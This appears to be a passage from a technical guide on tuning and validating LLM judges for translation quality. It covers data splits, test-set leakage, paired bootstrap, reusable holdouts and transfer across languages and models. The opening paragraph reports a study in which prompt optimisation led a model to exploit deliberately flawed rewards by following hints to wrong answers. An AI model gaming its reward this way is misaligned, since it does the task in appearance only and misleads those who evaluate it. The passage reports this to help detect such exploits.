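People can read a tuned prompt to see what the tuning added. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA on tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, half of the exam questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, earned the reward only if it followed the hint. Prompts that led the model to exploit a flaw often described the trick in plain words. After another language model deleted those descriptions, the model exploited the flaws less and did better on the intended task.

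A rater's habit resembles a flawed reward, since a prompt that copies it agrees more closely with the ratings even though the team may not want the habit copied. But the habit would be harder to spot than the exploits in this study, because most of the optimisers had instructions to look for exploits and the model that cleaned the prompts had information about which one to remove. "Mark unnecessary English loanwords as minor errors" looks like an ordinary style rule, and the team can only tell that it is one person's preference by checking a second expert's ratings or the guidelines.

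### Letting test items into the feedback or demonstrations

Mitra and Mahmud also measured the effect of using the test items as feedback when revising the prompt. In a separate run on the hearsay task, with GPT-5 as the optimiser, the original prompt got 44 of 64 test items right. The revised prompt got 47 right (73.4%), a gain of three, when the optimiser did not receive the test items, and 61 right (95.3%), an apparent gain of seventeen, when it received the same 64 items as feedback.

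This was a single run of two rounds with an early version of the optimiser, so the exact difference means little. The 95.3% also doesn't show that the second prompt is worse than the first. It may be better, because its optimiser had more examples to learn from, but no items were left to test it on.

An obvious copy of a test item in a prompt is easy to find. In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud told the optimiser not to reuse scenarios from the data, and they searched the final prompts for eight-word sequences that also appeared in the data. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had none, and the other three shared only a mathematical phrase or an answer template. This search can't detect a paraphrase, or a general-sounding rule that the optimiser wrote to fix one test item.

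With translation data, information from the test set can also enter the prompt in less obvious ways. A demonstration may contain another system's translation of a source text that is also in the test set. The experiment by Finkelstein and colleagues showed that such demonstrations can raise agreement a great deal without making the judge much better on new texts. If an expert rewrites the severity guidelines after discussing the test segments, and the team copies the new guidelines into the prompt, the prompt also contains information from the test, even though nobody pasted a segment into it.

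### How far the evidence applies to translation judges

Most of these experiments used tasks with one correct answer, small models or very few examples. The selection calculation still applies to translation with little change, because it depends only on the number of prompts, their similarity and the uncertainty of their scores. For an average error or a correlation, the team would replace the standard error of accuracy with that measure's standard error. The warning about test items applies to any task.

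It is less clear how often single-segment rules harm a translation judge. Expert ratings are noisier than exam answers, and when the model disagrees with an expert's mistake, an optimiser can turn that mistake into a rule. But a rated segment with several error spans and a comment contains more information than a yes or no, so 400 segments may support more rules than 400 exam questions would. A current frontier model might also apply a single-segment rule more sensibly than the small models in the TextReg tests did, or follow it more literally.

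The translation studies offer only indirect evidence of overfitting. Popov and colleagues kept their pool of demonstrations separate from the 600 English to Russian translations, but they used those same 600 translations both to choose the instructions and the number of demonstrations and to report agreement. With so few options to choose from, the gain from the two curated demonstrations with GPT-5.2 is too large to be luck, but luck could easily explain why the brief instructions narrowly beat the longest ones.

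Jawade and Wolfe found that small changes to the wording of the GEMBA-MQM prompt lowered agreement on the WMT22 test set. Kocmi and Federmann had already used that test set to develop the prompt, so it is unclear whether the original wording is better in general or only suits WMT22. However, Kocmi and Federmann kept one change that lowered their WMT22 score, which makes it less likely that they just chose the wording that scored best there.

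Removing the locale category helped only on the languages that had motivated the change. This result is still the closest thing to a measured generalisation gap for a translation judge. It came from a single edit made by hand, and an optimiser can make hundreds of edits to a prompt.

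## Dividing the expert data and limiting the search

To find out whether a gain in agreement carries over, the team needs ratings that had no influence on the prompt. Its 400 segments come from 40 documents, about ten segments each, so it can divide the sample like this:

| Part | Documents | Segments | What the team does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set | 12 | 120 | Reads the translations, scores and comments, and revises the prompt |
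| Selection set | 12 | 120 | Compares a few finished prompts by their overall agreement |
| Sealed test set | 16 | 160 | Runs the first and the final prompt, once |

The sealed set is the largest because the team will report the result from it, and running the test again can't make an imprecise result more precise. No formula gives the best sizes for the sets. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues, who had far more data, used only 20% of it for tuning.

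### The procedure step by step

1. Group documents that share text, such as two versions of one manual, and treat each group as a single document. Otherwise the team may test the prompt on sentences it has already read.
2. Sort the groups by type of text and translation system, and divide each type at random. With only 16 sealed documents, pure chance could leave out all the legal texts. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, divided hospital notes by type of diagnosis in this way. He also saved the list of notes in each part with a checksum, a code that reveals any later change to the list.
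3. Give the sealed ratings to somebody who doesn't write prompts. A person who has read an expert's comment can't forget it while drafting a rule.
4. Write down the main measure of agreement, the treatment of answers that the parser can't read, the number of prompts to compare and the point at which revision stops. If the team chooses the measure after seeing the results, it will tend to choose one that makes the new prompt look good.
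5. Revise the prompt on the tuning set.
6. Run the best few prompts on the selection set and look only at the totals. Reading individual failures would turn these segments into tuning data. The optimiser that Mitra and Mahmud tested did receive failures from the items that chose its prompts, so they treat accuracy on those items as a tuning result.
7. Fix the prompt, the model version, the settings and the parser. Then run the first and the final prompt on the sealed set and report the result, whatever it is.

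If the team revises the prompt again after a disappointing result, the 160 segments can no longer serve as a test set. New expert ratings for 160 segments would cost about $780 at the rates Popov and colleagues estimated.

### What leaks when related segments are separated

Suppose the team buys ratings of a second system's translations, and both systems translate "chard" in the gardening sentence as *Schmalz* (lard). One of the two translations is in the tuning set, and the team adds the expert's comment on it, that chard is *Mangold*, to the prompt. The judge then catches the same error in the other translation, which is in the sealed set, and measured agreement rises. This gain will barely carry over to the 10,000 new segments, because hardly any of them will mention chard. Finkelstein and colleagues' tests of same-source demonstrations suggest that this kind of leak can be large.

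Neighbouring sentences cause a milder version of the same problem, because they share product names, terminology and often a translator's habits. An expert's rating of one sentence can also depend on another. The ESA-based prompt in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* includes an instruction to pay particular attention to consistency across the whole document. If a translation uses *Paket* for a parcel in one sentence and *Sendung* in the next, the expert may mark only the second, and a judge given that sentence alone can't detect the inconsistency. Keeping whole documents together avoids both problems.

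### Holding out a system, a domain or a rater

Splitting the documents at random shows how well the judge performs on new texts of the same kind, translated by the same systems and rated by the same people. Whether that is enough depends on how the judge will be used.

A team that wants to rate the output of future systems should keep one system's translations out of tuning and selection. If four systems translated ten documents each, the sealed set could hold all ten from one system and six from the others. The team can then compare agreement with the experts on the held-out system and on the others, though with so few documents it could detect only a large difference. It should also hold out one domain if it expects to rate texts from new domains, for instance if the sample covers shop messages and manuals and the client will soon send contracts.

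For raters, a better method is to have a second expert rate the sealed segments independently. Because both experts rate the same translations, differences between texts can't distort the comparison. If the tuned prompt agrees with the original expert more than the initial prompt did, but doesn't agree more with the second expert, the tuning has probably fitted it to the original expert's habits. A team that only wants to reproduce one expert's judgement can skip this check.

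Holding out all three at once would leave too little data for tuning. The results would also be hard to interpret. If the held-out system translated only contracts, for example, the team couldn't tell whether the system or the type of text had caused a fall in agreement.

### Comparing two prompts on the same segments

Both prompts should rate the same segments, because a hard segment then lowers agreement for both and largely cancels out of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons, including ones for items that come in related groups. A paired bootstrap does the same job by simulation and works for any measure, including correlation and span F1:

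```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 16 documents from the 16 sealed ones, with replacement
    take all their segments (a document drawn twice counts twice)
    compute agreement with the experts for both prompts
    save the difference
sort the differences
the 250th and the 9,750th are the limits of a 95% interval
```

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of documents. The program draws whole documents because segments from one document are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases for the same reason. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times as large as those that ignore it. With only 16 documents, even the bootstrap interval tends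 to be slightly too narrow.

The team can estimate in advance what the sealed set will be able to detect. Suppose it counts the judge as right or wrong on each segment, for instance on whether the segment is error-free. Only segments on which the two prompts differ in this respect affect the comparison. If they make up a share c of n independent segments, and the true difference is small, the standard error of the difference is about

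√(c / n)

The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result at the 5% level. In Mitra and Mahmud's tests, between 6% and 35% of items changed outcome after revision. The table gives the smallest detectable difference, in percentage points, for 160 segments. The last column applies if changes on segments from the same document have a correlation of 0.1. With ten segments per document, that correlation multiplies the variance by 1.9.

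| Share of segments that change | Independent segments | Ten per document, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 10 | 14 |
| 35% | 13 | 18 |

A real three-point gain will therefore usually go undetected. Pairing still helps, because if each prompt were tested on a separate set of 160 segments and judged about 65% of them correctly, the smallest detectable difference would be 15 points instead of 10.

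An average error can be more sensitive. The general formality rule for the online shop corrected nine of 80 scores and made one worse, which lowered mean absolute error by 0.40. If formality errors are equally common in the sealed set, the smallest detectable reduction there is 0.30 if segments are independent and 0.41 if their correlation is 0.1. The correlation is probably higher, because these errors would cluster in the shop's own messages, so even a rule that corrects one score in nine is near the limit of what the sealed set can detect.

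The generalisation gap is harder to measure because it compares accuracy on different segments. With accuracy around 65%, 120 tuning segments and 160 sealed ones, the gap would have to be about 16 points to have the same 80% chance of being detected, even if all segments were independent. A small measured gap is therefore weak evidence that the prompt has not overfitted.

Larger samples do not always show which prompt is best. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) compared the ten leading entries in a photo-rating competition on 8,400 labels that had not been used to rank them. Only two of the other nine differed significantly from the top entry after correction for the number of tests. When prompts are this close, the team can choose the shorter or cheaper one.

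Some of the difference in results between two prompts is noise unrelated to their wording. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt again on 42 items, one outcome changed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends sampling several answers per item to reduce this noise. The team would therefore run each prompt perhaps three times and average the scores. This requires only more computation, but it can't make up for having few documents.

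### Cross-validation for smaller samples

A team with 100 segments from ten documents has too little data to divide into three separate parts. It can use five-fold cross-validation instead, which splits the documents into five pairs. The team revises the prompt on eight documents, tests the result on the remaining two, and starts again from the original prompt with a different pair left out. After five rounds, every segment has been used to test a prompt that was written without it.

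For each fold, the team has to repeat the whole procedure of reading the disagreements, writing rules, picking demonstrations and choosing among candidates. If it instead writes one prompt after reading all 100 segments and scores that prompt on each fold, the average score is as inflated as any score on a tuning set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the mistake with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They gave each of 20,000 items a random label and 10,000 random attributes, then split the items into two halves. They kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on each half, although nothing can predict a random label more than 50% of the time. They point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap would not have helped, because the same data would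 still have been used to choose the attributes and test the classifier.

Cross-validation suits automatic revision much better than revision by people, who remember in the second round what they read in the first. The team would need five editors who don't talk to one another, whereas an optimiser can start each run afresh.

Cross-validation produces five prompts, and its result measures the procedure that wrote them rather than any single prompt. The team then runs the same procedure on all 100 segments and uses the resulting prompt. The estimate is usually a little pessimistic for that prompt, because each of the five was tuned on less data. It is also uncertain, because there are only ten documents and the five tuning sets overlap heavily. If the team can only revise by hand, it may do better to write the prompt from the rater guidelines and use all 100 segments as a test.

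### Limits on the search

The sealed set reveals overfitting after it has happened. The team can also make overfitting less likely by limiting how many prompts it tries and what it includes in them.

The easiest way to limit the search is to test no more than about five prompts on the selection set, because the winner's expected gain from chance alone grows with the number of equally good candidates. The prompts should differ substantially, such as with and without demonstrations, rather than by a few words.

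A stopping rule set in advance prevents the team from carrying on until a lucky score appears. Murin's optimiser was set to stop after five rounds, or earlier if a round cut the rate of disagreement by less than two percentage points, if two rounds in a row brought no improvement, or if no remaining type of disagreement covered more than 50 cases. It ran for only two rounds. Later rounds often add little. In five of the seven searches that Mitra and Mahmud describe round by round, accuracy on the items used for selection peaked before the third and last round. In nine of the 20 rounds that produced a new prompt, the change broke more tuning items than it fixed. The team should therefore keep every version so that it can return to an earlier one.

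A cap on the prompt's length should apply only to text that the team added after reading the ratings, not to definitions copied from the rater guidelines. With a limit of 300 tokens, say, a new rule about loanwords may have to replace an older one or merge with it. A strict cap can do harm, so TextReg, the optimiser by Fu and colleagues, accepts a longer text if the task requires it. TextReg also favours corrections that recur. A team working by hand could do the same by adding a rule only after seeing the same disagreement in at least two documents.

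Before trying a prompt on the selection set, the team should use the tuning set to find and remove rules that no longer help, one at a time. After each deletion, it should retest the remaining rules with the shortened prompt, because two rules may cover the same errors, in which case the team can remove either one but not both. Overall agreement is a poor guide to whether a rule helps if the rule concerns few segments. For a rule about mixing *Sie* and *du*, for example, it makes more sense to look only at translations with that fault, including the team's own test sentences.

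Demonstrations need to come from segments that aren't used to measure agreement, because agreement on a segment is meaningless if the prompt already lists its errors. The team could reserve two of the twelve tuning documents for demonstrations and measure agreement on the other ten. The experts could then produce consensus ratings for the 20 segments in the reserved documents, since Popov and colleagues found that consensus ratings worked best as demonstrations.

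### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

The team might want to test prompts on its held-out segments many times without overfitting to them. Two methods from 2015 make this possible by limiting how much each test reveals about the segments.

In Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, a program holds the ratings and compares a prompt's agreement on the tuning set with its agreement on the held-out set. If the two differ by no more than a threshold, the program returns the tuning figure, so the team learns only that they are close. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure with some random noise. After returning a fixed number of these noisy figures, it stops answering. With a threshold of 0.04, a prompt that scores 0.80 on the tuning set and 0.78 on the held-out set would usually get the answer 0.80. A prompt that scores 0.85 and 0.74 would get something near 0.74.

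In the experiment with random labels, which had 10,000 held-out items, Thresholdout prevented the false result. The theorem requires about a million held-out items to guarantee with 95% probability that ten answers are all within 0.1 of the truth, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the values in their proof for direct use, and their experiment used less noise than the theorem demands. Even setting the theorem aside, the method fails with 120 segments in each set, because a prompt with a true accuracy of 65% on both sets would show a difference of more than 0.04 about half the time by chance. The program would keep treating these differences as overfitting and soon exhaust its budget.

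Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which participants submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public ranking. The program reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This keeps participants from adapting their entries to small random differences in score. In one version, the margin is the standard error of the paired difference. If a new prompt changes the outcome on 24 of the team's 120 selection segments, the margin is 4.9 segments, so the new prompt must get at least five more segments right than the best prompt so far.

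They tested this version on a simulated attack that combined random guesses according to their reported scores. With 4,000 labels, ordinary score reports made the combined guess look much better than chance, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They also reran a real competition with 1,785 entries and 3,600 public labels, and the ranking hardly changed. This shows that the method does little harm, but not that it helps, because the competition had little overfitting.

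The Ladder's formal guarantee is also too weak to help the team. With 120 segments and ten prompts, it limits the error only to about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the necessary sample grows with the inverse cube of the allowed error, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

The Ladder's rule is still worth following. A colleague can keep the selection ratings and report a new score only when a prompt beats the best score so far by the margin. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter method that returns only a yes or no. Neither method replaces the sealed set. Blum and Hardt call the margin a heuristic because each new prompt may depend on earlier answers and the program does not correct for repeated tests.

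### Two designs from other fields

Murin's study of hospital discharge notes is a good example of how to divide data. GPT-5.4 nano filled in a form for each note, using three differently worded prompts. The form included 17 fields, such as whether the patient had a kidney injury. An optimiser using GPT-5.4 revised one of the prompts on 150 notes. Murin then made no further changes to the prompts and ran all three once on 150 held-out notes, then on larger samples that overlapped with neither set. The median kappa for agreement among the three prompts' answers was 0.70 on both the tuning notes and the held-out notes, 0.66 on 1,000 further notes and 0.65 on 5,000.

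The prompts agreed nearly as often on new notes as on those used for tuning, and the larger samples make this more convincing than 150 notes alone could. But no human had labelled the notes, so the study can't show whether the forms were correct, as the prompts could agree by making the same mistake. The test for overfitting was also mild, because the optimiser changed only one prompt in two rounds, and one of the three pairs that Murin compared contained no revised prompt.

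Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had only a small set of expert ratings. Five experts rated a chemistry assistant's answers to 30 questions on four qualities, such as completeness. The researchers compared four judge models on all 30 questions and chose Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then took demonstrations from 20 of the questions and checked the judge on the other ten. Agreement with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a scale that gives half credit for a rating one step away.

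The ten questions have four ratings each, so the gain amounts to five of the 40 ratings moving one step closer to the experts'. The starting figure is also hard to reconcile with the disagreements that the researchers list for all 30 questions, which imply an average of about 0.93 before tuning. Either nearly all the disagreements fell among the ten check questions, or the two analyses measured agreement differently, for instance with one run of the judge instead of a majority of three.

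The ten questions were not fully separate from the rest either. The researchers had already used them to help choose the judge model. All the questions were also versions of 20 templates, mostly the same request in more or less formal language, and the researchers do not report keeping all versions of a template in the same part of the split. A demonstration may therefore have been a rewording of a check question, much like a second translation of the same source. The study makes it plausible that a few expert-rated examples can improve a judge and that a small team can try this cheaply, but it can't show how much of the gain would remain on new kinds of questions. The researchers later ran the tuned judge on 70 more questions, but no expert rated those answers, so this run does not further test the judge's agreement with experts.

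## Whether a tuned judge works on other languages, models and texts

A good result on the sealed test set is weak evidence that a tuned judge will work as well when the language pair, the kind of text or the underlying model changes. The client may ask for Italian next year or send whole manuals instead of single segments, and the provider may withdraw the judge model.

### Other languages and rating schemes

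Popov and colleagues developed their prompt on English-to-Russian translations and then applied it unchanged to five other translation directions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge model. The prompt had brief instructions and two curated English-to-Russian demonstrations. They sampled 450 translations for each of two directions from the MQM ratings of WMT23, and 300 for each of the other three from the ESA ratings of WMT25. The table gives span F1 against one human rater. The column for the ESA guidelines shows results for a prompt without demonstrations, which the researchers adapted from the instructions for human ESA raters.

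| Direction | Ratings | Second human | ESA guidelines | Brief instructions alone | With the two demonstrations | Three models merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | MQM | 35.7 | 36.4 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| Chinese to English | MQM | 42.9 | 42.9 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Czech to German | ESA | 27.2 | 32.1 | 29.7 | 28.3 | 30.4 |
| English to Italian | ESA | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.2 | 19.4 | 18.2 |
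| English to Chinese | ESA | 16.7 | 21.7 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 16.1 |

On both MQM sets, the judge with demonstrations agreed with the first rater more closely than a second human did (39.2 against 35.7, and 50.0 against 42.9), so the prompt as a whole works beyond Russian. But most of the gain from the demonstrations did not carry over to the other sets. The demonstrations raised F1 on English to Russian by 11.5 points with GPT-5.2 and by about nine with Claude Opus 4.6. They raised it by only 0.3 and 2.3 points on the MQM sets, and lowered it by 1.4 to 2.8 points on the ESA sets.

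This is probably not overfitting to particular segments, because the researchers chose the two demonstrations for their coverage of error types and severities, without looking at agreement. Instead, the judge seems to have learned from them how many errors these experts mark. Adding the demonstrations raised recall and lowered precision in all five directions, which helps when the human raters are as thorough as the Russian experts and hurts when they are not.

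The rating scheme appears to matter more than the language. The prompt adapted from the ESA guidelines did best on the three ESA sets but was well behind on the MQM sets. The language of the demonstrations made little difference. When the researchers replaced the Russian demonstrations with two in the translation direction being tested, F1 was no better than before, at 39.1 for English to German and 48.4 for Chinese to English. They attribute this to the way experts had agreed on the ratings in the original pool.

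Precision on the ESA sets was very low, at 22.1% for Czech to German, 11.6% for English to Italian and 10.7% for English to Chinese. Popov and colleagues think this is because ESA raters mark far fewer errors. Their figures allow a rough check, because under one-to-one matching, recall divided by precision equals the number of judge marks per human mark. That ratio is about 1.0 and 1.1 on the MQM sets, 1.8 for Czech to German, 5.2 for English to Italian and 5.7 for English to Chinese. At 5.2 judge marks per human mark, precision for English to Italian could not have exceeded 19% even if the judge had found every error the rater marked.

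This explanation accounts for much of the low precision, and it fits the English to Russian data, in which WMT's raters missed about seven in eight errors. Only an expert reading the judge's extra marks could establish whether they are real errors. The explanation also leaves out the raters' disagreement about which words were wrong. In Italian and Chinese, the second human marked roughly as many errors as the first, but only about a fifth of those marks matched. Because the raters disagreed as well as marking few errors, these two sets can't be used to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one.

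### Why the transfer results carry more weight

The main scores for English to Russian are 48.7 for a single call and 52.1 for three merged models. The researchers chose among twelve judge models and eleven ways of combining calls by comparing them on the same 600 translations they had already used to develop the instructions and demonstrations. Both scores come from those comparisons, so they may be somewhat too high. The researchers used the finished configurations on the five other sets, so luck in choosing a configuration can't have raised the scores there.

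The merged judge's 3.4-point lead over the single call did not hold on the other sets, where the difference ranged from −2.2 to +2.1 points and averaged about zero. Merging still raised recall in every translation direction, so it may suit a team that wants to miss as few errors as possible. A team that paid for it because of the 3.4-point lead would probably be disappointed.

GPT-5.4's lead over the second human depends on the one-character matching rule, which favours the model's long spans. The model may also have been trained on some of the WMT23 ratings, which were public long before it existed.

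### Five languages rated by native speakers

WMT data provide little evidence about most languages. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) had native speakers of five languages rate 160 translations from English into each language. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave every translation an ESA score and a score for adaptedness, or how well it suits a stated audience and purpose, such as a chat between friends. The table shows the judge's agreement with the human ratings as Krippendorff's alpha, followed by the Pearson correlation.

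| Language | ESA score | Adaptedness |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.862 / 0.867 | 0.817 / 0.820 |
| Indonesian | 0.865 / 0.867 | 0.696 / 0.748 |
| Ukrainian | 0.715 / 0.803 | 0.517 / 0.570 |
| Javanese | 0.701 / 0.736 | 0.654 / 0.658 |
| Khmer | 0.637 / 0.731 | 0.509 / 0.535 |

Agreement on the ESA score falls below the conventional minimum alpha of 0.667 only for Khmer, but agreement on adaptedness falls below it for three of the five languages. A translation can preserve the meaning without being well adapted. One Khmer translation received 100 for meaning but 50 for adaptedness because the rater found its tone too harsh. A team that has tuned a rule about formal address in German should therefore test formality separately in each new language, since good agreement on overall quality doesn't guarantee good agreement on formality. A stronger model may not help, since Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning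 did no better on the ESA score and slightly worse on adaptedness.

These figures are high for translation ratings, but there are reasons for caution. Merx and colleagues compare them with a correlation of 0.48 between human raters in the original ESA study, which used different texts and languages. They don't report how closely two native speakers agree on their own data, so it is unclear whether Khmer is harder for the judge or its human ratings are noisier. The smallest translation model often answered in the wrong language, for example in Indonesian instead of Javanese. If the rated samples include such failures, they will have raised the correlations, because both the judge and the human raters can score them easily.

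### A different judge model

GEMBA-MQM became popular with GPT-4 as its judge model, and Jawade and Wolfe found that it still works best with GPT-4. On the WMT22 test set, GPT-4 ordered translation systems correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the newer GPT-4o, and also did better on single segments. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4 on Chinese-to-English segments but ordered systems less accurately. Qwen 3, with reasoning off, marked far more errors than the other models, and several changes to the prompt did not fix this.

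Jawade and Wolfe conclude that the prompt is specialised to GPT-4. This is plausible but unproven, because GPT-4 may be a better judge than GPT-4o whatever the prompt. They would have needed to run their reworded prompts on GPT-4 as well to separate the two explanations, but they left it out because of its cost and usage limits. Formatting errors may also have contributed. Newer models are not worse in general, since OpenAI's o3, with a different prompt, ranked systems better than GPT-4 had.

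The English to Russian study is more encouraging. Popov and colleagues wrote the instructions and chose the demonstrations with GPT-5.2, then ran the resulting prompt on eleven other models. The last column below applies the WMT25 weights to the average numbers of minor and major errors.

| Rater | Span F1 | Errors marked per segment | Of these, major | Picks the better translation (%) | Average MQM score |
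|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | 4.26 | 0.90 | 65.0 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 5.57 | 1.55 | 67.0 | −11.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3 | 5.09 | 0.77 | 65.7 | −8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9 | 4.39 | 1.09 | 74.7 | −8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.4 | 3.96 | 0.66 | 68.0 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.6 | 11.96 | 6.12 | 53.0 | −36.4 |
| A further expert | 45.5 | 5.28 | 1.01 | 75.3 | −9.3 |

Several models did better with the prompt than the model it was written for, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was nearly useless with it. Switching from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 improved F1 and made the judge slightly better at choosing between two translations, but it also lowered the average score for the same texts by almost four points. A team with a fixed pass mark would therefore send many more translations to an editor.

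### Optimised prompts on other models

Evidence on whether optimised prompts still work with a different model comes from other tasks. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) used a version of GEPA to improve how Qwen3.5-9B sorts the messages of a busy chat channel into separate conversations. They optimised the prompt's instructions and the layout of the chat for each of four versions of the task. With Qwen, optimising the layout helped in all four versions, while optimising the instructions helped less reliably.

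When Takada and colleagues ran the same prompts on Gemma 4 12B, the pattern reversed. Changing the layout had looked like the most dependable improvement on the first model, but most of the optimised layouts did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma. The optimised instructions helped in the three versions where the optimiser had changed them. The researchers optimised each version only once and tried only one other model, so this may not be a general rule about layout and instructions.

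Other results are just as mixed:

- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving an optimised prompt to another model raised average accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 cases and lowered it in 16. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model made five others worse.
- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes prompts exchanged among eleven models on a task of judging whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy changed by −1.4% on average.
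- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually still helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, but by less, and in a few cases they did harm.

A large gain on the original model is thus no sign that a prompt will transfer.

### What to do when the model changes

The team should name an exact model version in its settings and save it with every score. Popov and colleagues warn that providers can change a model without notice or withdraw it. To detect an unannounced change, the team can rerun the judge every month on a few hundred saved translations and compare the scores and error counts with the earlier ones. This needs no expert ratings, but a difference suggests a change in the model only if it is larger than the usual variation between runs.

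Before a planned move to a new model, the team needs expert ratings and should run both the tuned prompt and the original on that model. If the tuned prompt no longer does better, the team can revise it on the tuning set, starting with the demonstrations and layout. The team should also recheck any pass mark or tie threshold. It can use the old sealed set once to check the unchanged prompt, but any further revision requires new ratings.

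Comparing candidate models with the old prompt alone can favour the wrong one. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) ranked five models on eight tasks, first with one shared prompt and then with instructions optimised for each model. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.23 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). On a set of school mathematics problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, and small differences can reorder a list of five models, so some of the reshuffling is probably noise. A team choosing between two or three judge models should still tune the prompt a little for each before it decides.

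### Longer texts

A judge tuned on single segments may miss errors when it receives a whole document. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu of Amazon took MQM data from WMT24 for three language pairs and gave judges the same translations one segment at a time, one document at a time, and in random groups of five documents. These inputs averaged about 100, 500 and 2,700 tokens, counting source and translation together. The judges used a GEMBA-MQM prompt that also asked for explanations.

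The models reported fewer errors in the same text when they were given more of it at once, although the number should ideally stay the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers averaged about 300 tokens for a whole document, but about 1,000 tokens in total when it judged the document's segments separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o also became less accurate at ranking translation systems. The researchers suspect that models have learned to give answers of a typical chat length. In a collection of ordinary chats, 99% of answers were shorter than 516 tokens, which is too short to list every error in a long document.

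When a team adds up penalties, this makes long translations look better than they are. If a document has ten minor errors, the judge might find all ten when scoring segment by segment and give −10, but find only four when scoring the whole document at once and give −4.

Domhan and Zhu tried several remedies:

- **Demonstrations of matching length.** Five rated examples about as long as the text barely increased the number of errors found, and accuracy still dropped on long inputs.
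- **A direct score.** Asking the model for an overall score after the error list did not solve the problem either.
- **One sentence at a time, with the whole document in view.** The prompt contains the full source and translation but asks about a single sentence. The number of errors stayed nearly constant. On groups of five documents, accuracy in ranking systems rose from 72.6% to 86.6% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 72.6% to 82.3% with Qwen2.5 32B.
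- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-4o on 43,307 rated examples of all three lengths. Its error counts became more consistent and its ranking accuracy stayed high, even for language pairs missing from the training data.

The third remedy is the practical one for a team with 400 segments. It took two to five times as long to run in the two models timed, but it lets the judge detect an inconsistent term by comparing it with the rest of the document. Its main weakness is that it misses omitted sentences, because there is no translated sentence to ask about, so the team would need a separate check for missing text.

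The human marks for the long inputs were joined from segment-level marks, so the study doesn't measure how well judges find errors that only a reader of the whole document would notice. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write longer lists of errors. It is safest to tune, test and use the judge on inputs of the same length, or to measure agreement again before changing the length.

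### Specialising in one set of texts

A developer who tests every new version of a translation system on the same source texts doesn't need a judge that works on other source texts. Finkelstein and colleagues' Specialist method suits this situation. For each segment, the prompt includes rated translations of that same segment as demonstrations, preferably all rated by one person.

To test the method, they treated each system in turn as the new one and left its ratings out of the prompt. The table gives average character F1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The second row uses the same pool of demonstrations, shuffled among the test segments.

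| Method | WMT23 | WMT24 |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL, a trained metric | 33.5 | 16.2 |
| Shuffled demonstrations | 34.7 | 24.5 |
| Specialist | 51.6 | 35.6 |

The Specialist beat xCOMET by 54% on WMT23 and by 119% on WMT24. The second figure overstates the improvement because xCOMET did badly on WMT24, where even shuffled demonstrations beat it easily. The Specialist's gain over shuffled demonstrations was between 45% and 50% on both sets. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about as much on WMT23 as Gemini did.

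The Specialist appears to do more than copy the errors it has seen. The researchers compared it with a simple program that marked a phrase in the new translation whenever a demonstration had marked the same phrase as wrong. The program scored 27.6 for English to German and 36.5 for Chinese to English, against 45.7 and 57.5 for the Specialist. When the researchers removed from the demonstrations every error that matched a real one in the new translation, the Specialist still scored 38.3 and 50.7. It evidently uses the ratings to work out which meanings and phrasings the rater accepts for that source, including when to leave a phrase unmarked.

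The method is legitimate if the developer wants to know how well a new system translates these exact texts, the prompt excludes that system's own ratings, and any report of the result explains how the judge works. The other systems' ratings then serve as background knowledge, like a teacher's notes from marking last year's answers to the same exam question. The method beat shuffled demonstrations for every Chinese to English system and for all but the weakest English to German system. Agreement with the expert ratings was lower for the best systems, which developers usually most want to compare.

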